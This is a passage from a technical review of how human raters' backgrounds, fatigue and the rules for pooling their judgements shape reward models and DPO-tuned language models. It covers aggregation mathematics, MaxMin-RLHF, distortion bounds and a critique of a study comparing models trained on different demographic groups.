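$$\bar{p}(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\sigma(r_s(A) - r_s(B))\big]$$

As an invented example, suppose that trainers choose the warmer of two answers 60% of the time when rested and 75% of the time when distressed, and that they make 40% of their judgements while distressed. Overall, they will choose the warmer answer 66% of the time. Hiring more trainers to work under the same conditions would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%.

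Shared conditions cause a further problem. If a difficult week affects everyone at a vendor, the trainers' errors go together and $n$ judgements of an item carry less information than they seem to. With a correlation of $\rho$ between trainers, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of only 0.05 between judgements would make 100 of them equivalent to about 17 independent ones. High agreement between trainers could then reflect shared strain, which a company would mistake for reliability in its quality checks.

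The mathematics shows what would follow if a trainer's state affected their preferences, but whether it does is an open question. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that most public evidence of psychological strain concerns people who label harmful content, and less concerns people who rank chatbot answers. The same workers may rotate between the two jobs, or the answers they rank may be distressing too.

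Their plan includes five predictions, thresholds for how large an effect must be to count, and a pilot study of publicly available models. They would look for answers that validate the user's feelings quickly and intensely before offering any advice, a style they call "survival level emotional authenticity". They acknowledge that they have yet to show this style can be measured reliably. Even if they find it, the cause would be hard to establish, since calm trainers who like warmth could produce the same style, as could a written principle about empathy. Outsiders also don't know how companies scheduled their trainers' work.

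The labelling experiment by Kern and colleagues may show an effect of fatigue. In the versions where annotators went through all their tweets for one label and then again for the other, they used each label less often when it came second: 54.4% instead of 59.0% for offensive language, and 31.8% instead of 33.5% for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest tiredness as one explanation for weaker results on the second batch. But judging the first label could also have changed annotators' standards for the second without tiring them.

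A direct experiment would randomise working conditions. Deliberately exposing trainers to distressing material is hard to justify, but a researcher can give half of them shorter sessions and more breaks, and have everyone judge the same pairs of answers at the same times of day. If the extra rest changes which answers trainers prefer, and not just how consistently they choose, that would support the hypothesis.

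A trainer's state isn't part of background as defined here, but the two can be related. One group of trainers may work more night shifts, or be more upset than others by insults aimed at their own group. A difference in strain could then look like a difference in values. If researchers assign the breaks randomly within each group, the interaction in the regression shows whether the gap between the groups is smaller among trainers who had time to rest.

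## Combining the ratings of people who disagree

A developer who collects judgements from several groups has to turn them into one training signal. Developers usually put all the preference pairs into one file without the trainers' names. This sets how much each group counts, even if nobody at the company chose those weights.

### How group shares set the score

Suppose trainers from groups A and B compare a warm answer with a brisk one. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the judgements, and $p_g$ the probability that its members prefer the warm answer. The pooled probability is the weighted average

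$$p = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$$

If the reward model scores the warm answer $d$ points above the brisk one, its average loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of this loss is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$, which gives

$$d = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The learned score gap is therefore the log-odds of the pooled probability. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for any number of groups.

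Suppose group A prefers the warm answer with probability 0.6 and group B with probability 0.2. If A supplies 70% of the judgements, the pooled value is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.48$ and the score gap is −0.08. If A supplies 80%, the pooled value is 0.52 and the gap is +0.08. The gap changes sign when A's share passes 75%, even though each group's preferences stay the same.

Each group's share is its share of the judgements, which can differ from its share of the trainers. If 80% of the trainers belong to group A but those in group B work twice as fast, B supplies a third of the judgements. The pooled value then falls to 0.47, which again favours the brisk answer.

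### From a small gap to a large change in behaviour

Optimisation can magnify a score gap as small as 0.08. The exact solution given earlier multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so training multiplies the odds of the warm answer over the brisk one by $e^{d/\beta}$. A smaller penalty $\beta$ for leaving the starting model makes this change larger. The table assumes a starting model that writes each answer half the time.

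| Group A's share | Score gap | Warm answers, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.08 | 48% | 31% | 2% |
| 75% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | +0.08 | 52% | 69% | 98% |

With $\beta$ at 1, the model gives each answer as often as the pool prefers it. With a weak penalty, it nearly always writes whichever answer slightly more raters prefer. The result also depends on the starting model. One that begins by writing the warm answer 1% of the time reaches only about 2% when 80% of raters prefer that answer and $\beta$ is 0.1.

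Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, found that DPO strongly amplified the majority preference among simulated trainers. They ended each answer in a public dataset with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated trainers then voted. Most were given a preference for names that sound Black, and a third leaned the other way. When two answers differed only in the name, the favoured name won with log-odds of 0.70, or about 67% of the time. The starting model used both kinds of name about equally. After DPO, it gave the favoured kind a probability of 99%, so the dissenting third had almost no visible influence.

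Amplification is less predictable with real trainers. In MultiPref, longer answers won about 73% of the votes against shorter ones, and answers with Markdown formatting won about as often against answers without it. DPO lengthened a small model's answers from an average of 289 tokens (word fragments) to 385, but raised its rate of Markdown only from 58% to 62%, a change within the variation between training runs. The formula describes training that reaches its exact optimum, and real training can fall well short of that for some traits.

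### When there are more than two answers

When there are several possible answers, an answer's learned score also depends on which others trainers compared it with. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if trainers compare all pairs equally often, the learned scores rank answers by Borda count. This long-established voting rule scores each answer by its average probability of beating each of the others.

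Suppose 60% of trainers prefer X to Y and Y to Z, while the other 40% prefer Y to Z and Z to X.

| Answer | Beats X | Beats Y | Beats Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Y gets the highest score, although most people prefer X to Y. Without Z among the candidates, X would have won, so a researcher who changes the candidate answers can change which group gets its way. Y's win isn't necessarily a bad outcome, since Y is nobody's last choice.

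Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives trainers who understand it a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer Z to Y, Y's count falls to 40%, and X wins with 60%. Nobody gains by lying if the system instead picks a trainer at random and follows that person's choice. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a single model can reproduce the average effect of such a lottery, at least when a weighted sum of an answer's features can describe everyone's preferences.

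Sometimes no set of scores fits the majority's preferences. If three equal groups rank the answers X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. To match these preferences, a model would have to score X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, which is impossible. Dong and Yu (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, add that the problem depends on which answers the reward model can tell apart. A model that treats X and Y as the same answer avoids this cycle but loses a distinction that people care about. Their results also cover DPO.

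### When rating habits cancel

Pools also combine people who use rating scales differently. In this invented example, a generous trainer and a strict one rate the same two answers from 0 to 100.

| | Warm answer | Brisk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generous trainer | 90 | 80 |
| Strict trainer | 60 | 50 |

Both trainers prefer the warm answer by 10 points. If the developer forms each pair from one person's ratings, both pairs show the same preference, and the difference in generosity doesn't affect the result. But if the strict trainer rated only the warm answer and the generous trainer rated only the brisk one, the developer would compare 60 for the warm answer with 80 for the brisk one and conclude that the brisk answer is better.

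In general, suppose trainer $i$ gives an answer of quality $q$ the rating $a_i q + b_i$, where $b_i$ is generosity and $a_i$, a positive number, is how widely the trainer spreads ratings. The difference between one trainer's ratings of two answers is

$$(a_i q_1 + b_i) - (a_i q_2 + b_i) = a_i(q_1 - q_2)$$

When a developer compares two ratings from the same trainer, it doesn't matter how generous the trainer is overall, and how widely they spread their ratings can't change which answer is preferred. The spread still matters if the developer trains on the size of the difference, because trainers who use the whole scale then count for more. A trainer who gives both answers 100 provides no preference pair.

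If different people rate different answers, a habit shared by a group can create a false preference for the answers that group rated. Averaging the ratings doesn't fix this unless each answer gets the same mix of raters.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) measured the rating habits of 1,394 PRISM participants by estimating a separate $a_i$ and $b_i$ for each person and pulling uncertain estimates towards the overall average. Compared with using one formula for everyone, this reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. The accuracy of predicting which of two answers a person preferred stayed at 68.3%, as the algebra implies. Most of the improvement came from learning each person's average rating, and much of it remained when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they carried no information about the answers.

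Raj also tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English predicted the habits. Only the link between gender and generosity remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. In PRISM, at least, rating habits mostly vary from person to person, so adjusting the ratings by demographic group would miss most of them.

### What each procedure keeps and discards

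The next table compares seven procedures. It assumes 1,000 preference pairs, each judged by four people from group A and one from group B, for a total of 5,000 judgements.

| Procedure | Preserves | Loses | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | How evenly people split | Who was on each side | 5,000 |
| Average the ratings | Strength of preference, if people use the scale alike | The spread of opinion | 1,000, minus ties |
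| Majority vote | Which answer is more popular | The size of the majority | 1,000 |
| Keep only unanimous items | Clear cases | Everything that people dispute | Often far fewer than 1,000 |
| Reweight to a population | The population's split, if the trainers are typical of their groups | Precision | 5,000, worth about 3,200 |
| Model individuals | Who prefers what | Accuracy for people with few ratings | 5,000, spread over all trainers |
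| Protect the worst-off group | A minimum level of satisfaction | Some satisfaction of larger groups | 4,000 for A's reward model and 1,000 for B's |

Averaging and majority vote can produce different winners. Suppose one trainer rates a warm answer 40 points higher than a brisk one, and three others rate it 10 points lower. The warm answer wins by 2.5 points on average, but the brisk answer wins the vote three to one. Averaging gives more weight to trainers with strong feelings, but also to those who habitually use the ends of the scale.

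Majority vote also exaggerates the lead of the more popular answer. With the probabilities from the first example (0.6 in group A and 0.2 in group B), 52% of all judgements favour the warm answer, but it wins the majority vote in 54% of panels of five and about 58% of panels of 25. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and exact optimisation, the trained model would write the warm answer 69% of the time if the developer keeps every rating, and 86% if the developer uses majority votes from panels of five.

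Keeping only unanimous items is the most drastic choice for a study of background. If all 1,000 pairs in the example are equally contested, only about 46 remain. Real datasets contain easier items, so more would be kept, but those would be the items the groups agree on. A researcher could then train two nearly identical models and wrongly conclude that the groups have similar preferences.

These procedures change the amount of data as well as its content. A model trained on individual ratings may differ from one trained on majority votes because it saw five times as many examples. Ali and colleagues trained models on several of these versions of the same ratings, with results described in the next section. A safe practice is to keep the individual ratings and produce every version from them, with equal numbers of examples where possible.

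### Reweighting the pool by copying judgements

Reweighting applies the survey weights described earlier to the training data. In the example, if the population is half A and half B, the pooled value for the warm answer falls from 0.52 to 0.40, and the model writes it about 2% of the time instead of 69%.

*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simple way to weight judgements, called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR). The developer scales each judgement's survey weight to a whole number and includes the judgement that many times.

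They tested PAIR with simulated annotators on the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had collected. For each tweet, they started with the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. They subtracted a fixed amount, between 5 and 30 percentage points, to get the probability that a type A annotator would call it offensive, and added the same amount for type B. Half of the simulated annotators were type A and half were type B. They then built four training sets.

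| Training set | Judgements per tweet |
|---|---|
| Representative | 6 A and 6 B |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 A and 3 B |
| Unbalanced, same size | 9 A and 3 B |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 A, 3 B and a copy of each of the 3 B |

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model that classifies text, on each of the four training sets with five random seeds. For offensive language, they measured error as the average distance between the model's predicted probability and the share of real annotators who had called the tweet offensive. The adjusted models had about the same error as the representative ones. The unbalanced models had a larger error, which grew as the two types of annotator disagreed more. Yet all four sets gave similar F1 scores, a common measure of how accurate yes-or-no classifications are. A study that reports only such a measure could therefore miss an effect of who did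 the rating.

PAIR did not help with hate speech in the full set of tweets. Eckman and colleagues suggest that the label was too rare, at about 17% of judgements. The simulation may also be responsible. If 5% of annotators call a tweet hateful, and the simulation puts type A 20 points below that and type B 20 points above, type A's rate would be −15%. A probability can't be negative, so type A ends up at 0% and type B at 25%. The simulated population then averages 12.5%, but the test still compares the model with the original 5%. This would explain why the unbalanced models sometimes had a smaller error than the representative ones. PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech on tweets that divided annotators fairly evenly, where this problem doesn't arise.

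The simulation is a favourable test because group membership was the only thing that made annotators differ systematically. With real people, weighting by age does not correct a difference caused by attitudes. Copying judgements also adds no new opinions. The adjusted set has 12 judgements per tweet, based on nine real ones, but the formula for effective sample size implies that they carry only as much information as eight unweighted judgements.

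### Modelling individuals and choosing a jury

A developer can predict how each trainer would judge a new item and decide afterwards whose predictions to count, instead of fixing each trainer's weight before training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system for toxic comments. The user specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four racial groups. The system draws matching people from the dataset, predicts each one's rating, repeats this with many juries, and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

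The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries, which had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's make-up implied. The resulting classifications differed from a standard model's on 14% of comments. The jury system also predicted the chosen jurors' ratings more accurately than the standard model, with an average error of 0.62 points compared with 1.05.

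It isn't clear how much of the 14% comes from the choice of jury. The jury system also predicted the dataset's ordinary averaged labels better than the standard model did (an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41), so the two models would probably disagree on some comments even if the jury's composition stayed the same. Running the jury system with both the original and the new composition would isolate the effect of the change. The share of non-binary jurors also increased greatly, so their votes are probably predictions about a small number of real people.

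Jury learning classifies comments, but a developer could use its predicted votes as preference data to train a chatbot. The developer could then change the makeup of the jury without recruiting more trainers. The method needs many judgements from each trainer, each labelled with that trainer's identifier.

A model can learn how much people disagree about an answer even if the dataset doesn't identify them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of one number. They tested it on Anthropic data in which some trainers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The content of the answers accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on one standard at a time, but only 53% when they mixed the two. The method detected the mixture without data on which standard each trainer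 had used, but it cannot identify which groups disagree.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that a single reward model must misrepresent a group more as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the pool shrinks. They tested this by having GPT-4 simulate two groups of trainers with different preferences. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

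| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a group that made up a third of the pool had already lost nearly all its influence.

The alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, groups trainers by their choices. It assigns each person to whichever of several reward models best predicts their judgements, retrains each reward model on its members' judgements, and repeats. Each step of language model training then aims to raise the reward of the group that currently receives the least. In one test, the minority preferred the new model's answers to the starting model's 60% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained on a 10:1 pool. For the majority, the figures were 57.5% for the new model and 55% for the pooled one. GPT-4 did the judging here too,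 on only 50 prompts, but the minority also gained in the other two tests.

The groups may be harder to find in messier data. In the experiment with signatures, Ferrara and colleagues applied a similar sorting method to three planted groups of 20 trainers, and it put 54 to 58 of the 60 trainers into a single group. *MPO* (2025) adds that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of computation because it needs several reward models, and that its training can be unstable.

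Deciding who is worst off is also a problem. Adding ten points to every score in one group's reward model would make that group look satisfied without changing how well the model fits the data. The developer has to choose a common baseline, such as each group's satisfaction with the starting model, and the choice may change which group counts as worst off. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a more flexible rule that maximises average benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group, but it also requires a way to compare benefits between people.

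Protecting the worst-off group does little to remove a bias that all groups share. Ferrara and colleagues tried giving more weight to whichever group the model currently fits worst, which removed only 4% to 18% of the shift towards the favoured names. Their own method, which estimates each trainer's bias towards a specified feature, removed 81% to 95%. But the developer can't tell from the votes alone whether a shared preference is a bias. If everyone prefers longer answers, they may be biased towards length, or longer answers may be better, so the developer has to decide what to remove.

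### How far pooled training can depart from what people want

Choices between two responses leave out information a developer needs, even if the developer only wants to satisfy people on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and mildly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which greatly harms the minority who need them. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

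Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They measure each person's benefit from an answer, $u$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and assume that people choose answer $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(k[u(x)-u(y)])$, where a higher $k$ means more consistent choices. Distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit of the trained model. If each person supplies only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

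$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

An example with $k = 5$ shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 20% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer X and nothing from Y, while 80% get 0.1 from Y and nothing from X. The minority choose X 99% of the time and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so the pooled choices split almost exactly 50–50. But X has an average benefit of 0.20 and Y only 0.08. A person can't choose an answer more than 100% of the time, so a strong preference adds less to the count than its strength would justify. If there are many answers like Y, a developer can't identify X from the data.

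For $k = 5$, the formula gives 2.5. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the worst-case distortion of RLHF and DPO is above 2.5 but at most 6.4. When the model must stay close to its starting point, their worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with $k$. This can happen if trainers mostly compare answers that the model rarely writes, because the reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the answers the model chooses between. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a model to do well in head-to-head comparisons with any other permitted model, and its distortion never exceeds the minimum of 2.5.

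These figures describe the worst possible populations, and nobody has measured distortion in a commercial model. They are still a reason to check that trainers compare the kinds of answers the starting model usually writes, although Gölz and colleagues leave open how much that would help RLHF. Gölz and colleagues also note that several comparisons from the same person could, in principle, reveal patterns that single comparisons can't. Standard pooled training ignores those patterns, but researchers can look for them if they record which trainer made each judgement.

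## Training models on different groups' feedback

Researchers can test directly whether two groups' feedback produces different models by tuning one copy of a model on each group's feedback and comparing the copies. Comparing the groups' ratings isn't enough, because combining the ratings and optimising a model on them can shrink or magnify the gap between the groups. Any two sets of people will produce slightly different models, even if their backgrounds are the same, so researchers also have to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

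### Changing the people and nothing else

In a hypothetical study with 100 liberal and 100 conservative trainers (all numbers here are invented), the researcher assigns each liberal a conservative partner, and both judge the same 20 pairs of answers. Each pair goes to four liberals and their four partners, so 500 pairs give 2,000 judgements per group. Each trainer compares two answers with each other, so it doesn't matter if one group is more generous than the other.

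Both models start as copies of the same model and use the same learning rate, $\beta$ and number of training steps. It is best to choose these settings beforehand on other data, because a researcher who keeps adjusting them may stop when the models happen to differ. Each run also has its own seed and data order, so the researcher trains several models per group and compares the averages.

The partners also make it easy to measure the effect of chance. For each liberal and their partner, the researcher tosses a coin to decide whose judgements go into half A and whose go into half B. Each half then has 100 people, 2,000 judgements on the same items, and roughly the same mix of politics. If models trained on the two halves differ by 8 points in how often they give warm answers, an 8-point gap between the liberal and conservative models is not evidence that the trainers' politics made a difference.

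Splitting the trainers by coin toss 19 times turns this into a formal test. If politics made no difference, the political split would be like any random split and would have a one in 20 chance of producing the largest of the 20 gaps. Training with more random seeds on the same two groups can't replace this control, because the people in each group stay the same.

The same partners allow graded mixtures. For a pool that is 25% liberal, the researcher takes the liberal's judgements from 25 partnerships and the conservative's from the other 75. The number of people and the items stay the same. The results might look like this:

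| Share of liberals in the pool | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm answers from the model | 44% | 49% | 61% | 68% | 71% |

The steps needn't be equal, since optimisation can make the model change quickly near the point where the pool's preference flips. But if the half-and-half pool gave 80%, well above both extremes, noise or a mistake in the training code would be a more likely explanation than the trainers' politics. The mixtures are also more relevant in practice than the extremes, because a developer is more likely to raise a group's share by 20 points than to hire only liberals.

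### Planting a bias that the study should find

If the two models behave alike, the groups may agree, or the training may be too weak to pass on a difference between them. To tell which, the researcher can add a known difference to one group's feedback and check whether the models then behave differently.

The signed answers that Ferrara and colleagues used to study amplification show how to do this. They took names that suggest a gender and a race from published lists. Simulated trainer $k$ then preferred answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

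$$P_k(1 \succ 2) = \sigma\big(r_1 - r_2 + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

- $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the quality scores of the two answers.
- $\delta$ is 1 if an answer carries the favoured kind of name and 0 if not.
- $\theta_k$ is the strength of this trainer's bias.

If both answers have the same kind of name, the bias cancels. Each trainer's $\theta_k$ varied around the average for one of three groups, and four of the 60 trainers voted on each pair. No training method had access to the true $\theta_k$ values, which were used only to produce the votes and score the outcome.

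The starting model signed with men's and women's names about equally often, so any later imbalance had to come from the votes. After DPO, the probability of a woman's name was 96% in a model with half a billion parameters and 97% in one with 8 billion. The researchers read these figures directly from the probabilities the models assigned to each name, so they didn't need a judge to score the answers. Across three training runs, the 95% interval for the smaller model extended only half a percentage point either way.

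That bias was strong. With an average $\theta_k$ near 1, a typical trainer chose the favoured name 73% of the time when the answers were equally good. A study that detects this bias might still miss a preference of 55%, which corresponds to a $\theta_k$ of 0.2. The planted difference should therefore be about as large as the smallest real difference the researcher cares about.

Researchers can plant a bias in real judgements without changing any trainer's choice. After the trainers have finished, the researchers add signatures to the answers at random, so that when the names in a pair differ, the chosen answer has the marked name half the time. Then, in one group's data only, they swap the signatures in a fifth of the pairs where the rejected answer has the marked name. That group now appears to prefer the marked name 60% of the time. If the two groups' models use the marked name equally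 often, the study couldn't have detected a 10-point difference in warmth either.

Ferrara and colleagues also proved that, as long as shared comparisons link all the trainers, the votes determine how much the trainers' biases differ but not their average bias. For example, a model trained on liberals' feedback may differ from one trained on conservatives' because liberals favour warmth, because conservatives dislike it, or both. Comparing the two models isn't enough to tell which group's preference is closer to an unbiased one.

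### Seven models trained on Americans and Germans

The most complete experiment with real people so far is by Ali and colleagues, presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2026. They recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, removed about a quarter for failing quality checks, and kept 1,095. Each person rated five items on five dimensions: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity and openness, stereotypical bias, and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 per dimension.

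The 1,761 items were answers to prompts about gender, many of them hostile. An uncensored model wrote the answers under five instructions, such as to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. This gave the trainers more to disagree about than ordinary chatbot answers would. Raters of the same item gave different scores on the five-point scale in 85% of cases.

The paper's supplement shows that the percentages reported for the gaps between groups are changes in odds, which can look larger than the differences in the share of people who agree. The model that produced them merged the five points of the scale into "agree", "neutral" and "disagree". The last column below converts each odds ratio into the share of people who agree with the statement, assuming that 40% of the comparison group do.

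| Reported difference | Odds ratio | Share who agree, compared with 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Men find answers 18% less toxic than women do | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men find answers 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women do | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives find answers 27% more emotionally aware than liberals do | 1.27 | 46% |
| Conservatives find answers 27.9% more sensitive than liberals do | 1.28 | 46% |
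| Black participants find answers 44% more emotionally aware than White participants do | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black participants find answers 58% more sensitive than White participants do | 1.58 | 51% |
| People aged 51–60 find answers 40.6% less helpful than those aged 18–30 do | 0.59 | 28% |

The paper's abstract wrongly gives the political gap in emotional awareness as 27.9%, which is the figure for sensitivity. The tables contain 70 comparisons with a reference group. If background made no difference, about 3.5 of them would be significant at the 5% level by chance, and seven were. Some of the seven are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the political gap in emotional awareness is less certain, with a p-value of 0.01.

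The researchers then used DPO to tune separate models on the ratings of different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers, with toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and emotional awareness as yes or no. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings ($p = 0.010$), which means about five more answers in 100 were rated as emotionally aware. Models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on Black participants' ratings ($p = 0.001$). Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's ratings ($p = 0.002$).

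Ali and colleagues picked these three comparisons because the groups' ratings had differed on those dimensions. Part of each gap may be due to chance in who signed up, so choosing the clearest gaps and then training on the same people's ratings tends to exaggerate the effect. A new sample would probably show smaller differences.

They also found that models trained on different groups' ratings differed only on the dimension the groups had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than models trained on men's. But the study could hardly have detected a difference in emotional awareness. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.243 and raised emotional awareness by 0.068. In the same proportion, the gender difference of 0.035 in toxicity would change emotional awareness by about 0.01, which is less than one standard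 error in comparisons like these.

### Higher ratings, lower scores

Conservatives and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. Both results can hold because preference pairs record only which of two answers a person rated higher, so a group's tendency to give higher ratings overall cancels out.

What a model learns depends on how far apart a group's ratings of different answers are. In this invented example, two groups rate the emotional awareness of a comforting answer and a blunt one on a scale from 1 to 5.

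| | Comforting answer | Blunt answer | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict group | 3.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Generous group | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

If the probability of preferring the comforting answer is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between the two answers' ratings, the strict group prefers it 88% of the time and the generous group 73%. Training therefore pushes the generous group's model less strongly towards comforting answers, even though that group rated both answers higher.

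The result for gender fits the same explanation if women gave higher toxicity ratings mostly to the worst answers, but the paper reports only average gaps, so this is a guess. A researcher with the individual ratings could test it by comparing how much each group's ratings differ between the answers that GPT-4o-mini classified as emotionally aware and the rest.

The difference in scores could also come from the judge, GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of emotional awareness may be closer to the standards of White and liberal participants. Black participants might prefer answers that they find considerate but GPT-4o-mini scores low. A lower score would then mean only that the trained model had learned a different standard, and would not show that liberals make better trainers for an empathetic chatbot.

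### How the ratings became pairs

Trainers rated one answer at a time, but DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. According to the supplement, the higher-rated answer became the preferred one. The supplement doesn't explain which answers the researchers paired, or whether both ratings in a pair came from the same person.

The two ratings in a pair on a single prompt must mostly have come from different people. If each prompt had at most five answers, one for each instruction, and people received five items at random, only about 2% of participants would have seen two answers to the same prompt. A pair rated by different people can show a false preference when a strict person rated one answer and a generous person the other. This adds noise to both groups' data, and more to the data of a group whose members differ more in strictness.

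The groups were also small. The sample included 138 Black participants, who supplied at most 690 ratings per dimension. Because Ali and colleagues trained each group's model on the same number of ratings, the White group's model could also use at most 690 per dimension, although there were 748 White participants. There were 208 conservatives, including those who called themselves "rather conservative".

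The two groups rated different samples of items from the same set. If each group's 690 ratings fell at random on the 1,761 items, each group covered about 570 items, and the other group also rated only about a third of those. This difference doesn't favour either group on average, but it can make two models differ for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. Assigning partners to the same items would have removed the difference.

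Equal numbers of ratings don't make the groups alike in other traits either. The regression used to estimate the rating gaps controls for the other recorded traits, but the paper mentions no such adjustment for the training sets. The White trainers included both Germans and Americans, so if nearly all the Black trainers lived in the United States, the comparison between the two groups was partly a comparison between countries.

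### Rules for combining ratings, with unequal amounts of data

Ali and colleagues compared the effects of trainers' backgrounds with those of technical choices. The next table shows how much each of five ways of combining everyone's ratings reduced toxicity compared with the untuned models. The approximate number of usable labels can be calculated from totals in the paper.

| Rule | Labels | Change in toxicity |
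|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each item | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's label | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | about 260 | −0.039 |

The figures don't quite support their conclusion that disagreement carries useful information, which they base on keeping all ratings having worked about 53% better than majority vote. Averaging removes the disagreement within an item, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority vote works badly with about three raters and five possible answers because the raters often all choose different answers. The researchers broke these ties at random, which made majority vote similar to picking one rater's label, and the two rules gave similar results. The unanimous set did worst, but it had only about a twentieth as many labels as the full set.

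Training on binary ratings reduced toxicity by 0.198, compared with 0.242 for five-point ratings. The amount of data changed here too, because the binary version left out every "neutral" rating. The researchers converted the binary ratings from five-point answers, and people who have to choose between yes and no might answer differently.

Even so, replacing men with women changed toxicity by 0.035, which is less than the change from switching from a binary to a five-point scale (0.044) or from keeping all ratings instead of taking a majority vote (0.084). The technical comparisons are also more reliable in one respect. They process the same people's ratings in two ways, so any peculiarity of the sample affects both sides, whereas the group comparisons use different people on each side, so a peculiarity of one sample can affect the measured difference.

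Background looks more important for emotional awareness. Tuning on everybody's ratings raised it by only 0.083, and the difference between liberal and conservative trainers was 0.049, more than half that increase.

### Seven models, one set of people

Ali and colleagues repeated each comparison on seven starting models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They pooled the results using a method from medical research that weights each model according to how precise its result is and how much results vary between models. The p-values therefore concern whether the difference would appear in another model trained on the same ratings.

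All seven "Black" models learned from the same 138 participants, so the results provide little evidence about whether the difference would appear with other people. The reported p-value for ethnicity implies a standard error of about 0.014. If, for illustration, replacing both groups with new people of the same ethnicities typically moved the difference by another 0.03, the standard error would be about 0.033, and the observed difference of 0.046 would be only 1.4 standard errors from zero.

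Comparing models trained on random halves of the participants would replace that invented 0.03 with a measured number, but the paper describes neither this control nor repeated training runs with different seeds. The researchers removed randomness from how finished models write their answers, which doesn't remove it from training.

The seven models are also less varied than seven unrelated models would be. All lack the usual safety training, and several are related, including two WizardVicuna models and three based on Llama 3. The model that wrote the answers is also a WizardVicuna model.

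The supplement contains something close to a negative control, an outcome that the trainers' background shouldn't affect. The researchers gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. Depending on the starting model, the version trained on White participants scored from 2.9 points lower to 2.6 points higher than the version trained on Black participants. The average difference across the seven models was 0.2 points. This small average makes a general fault in one group's training less likely, but the range shows how far two versions of the same model can differ without an obvious reason.

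### Neutral conversations from four countries

Trainers' background might also influence a model on topics they never discussed. Researchers at Stanford University tested this in a small experiment, which they call preliminary, using feedback from Americans, Britons, Chileans and Mexicans in PRISM. They used only conversations in which people could talk about anything, and left out those about values or controversies. For each country, they tuned a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on about 600 pairs of answers, each with one high-rated and one low-rated answer.

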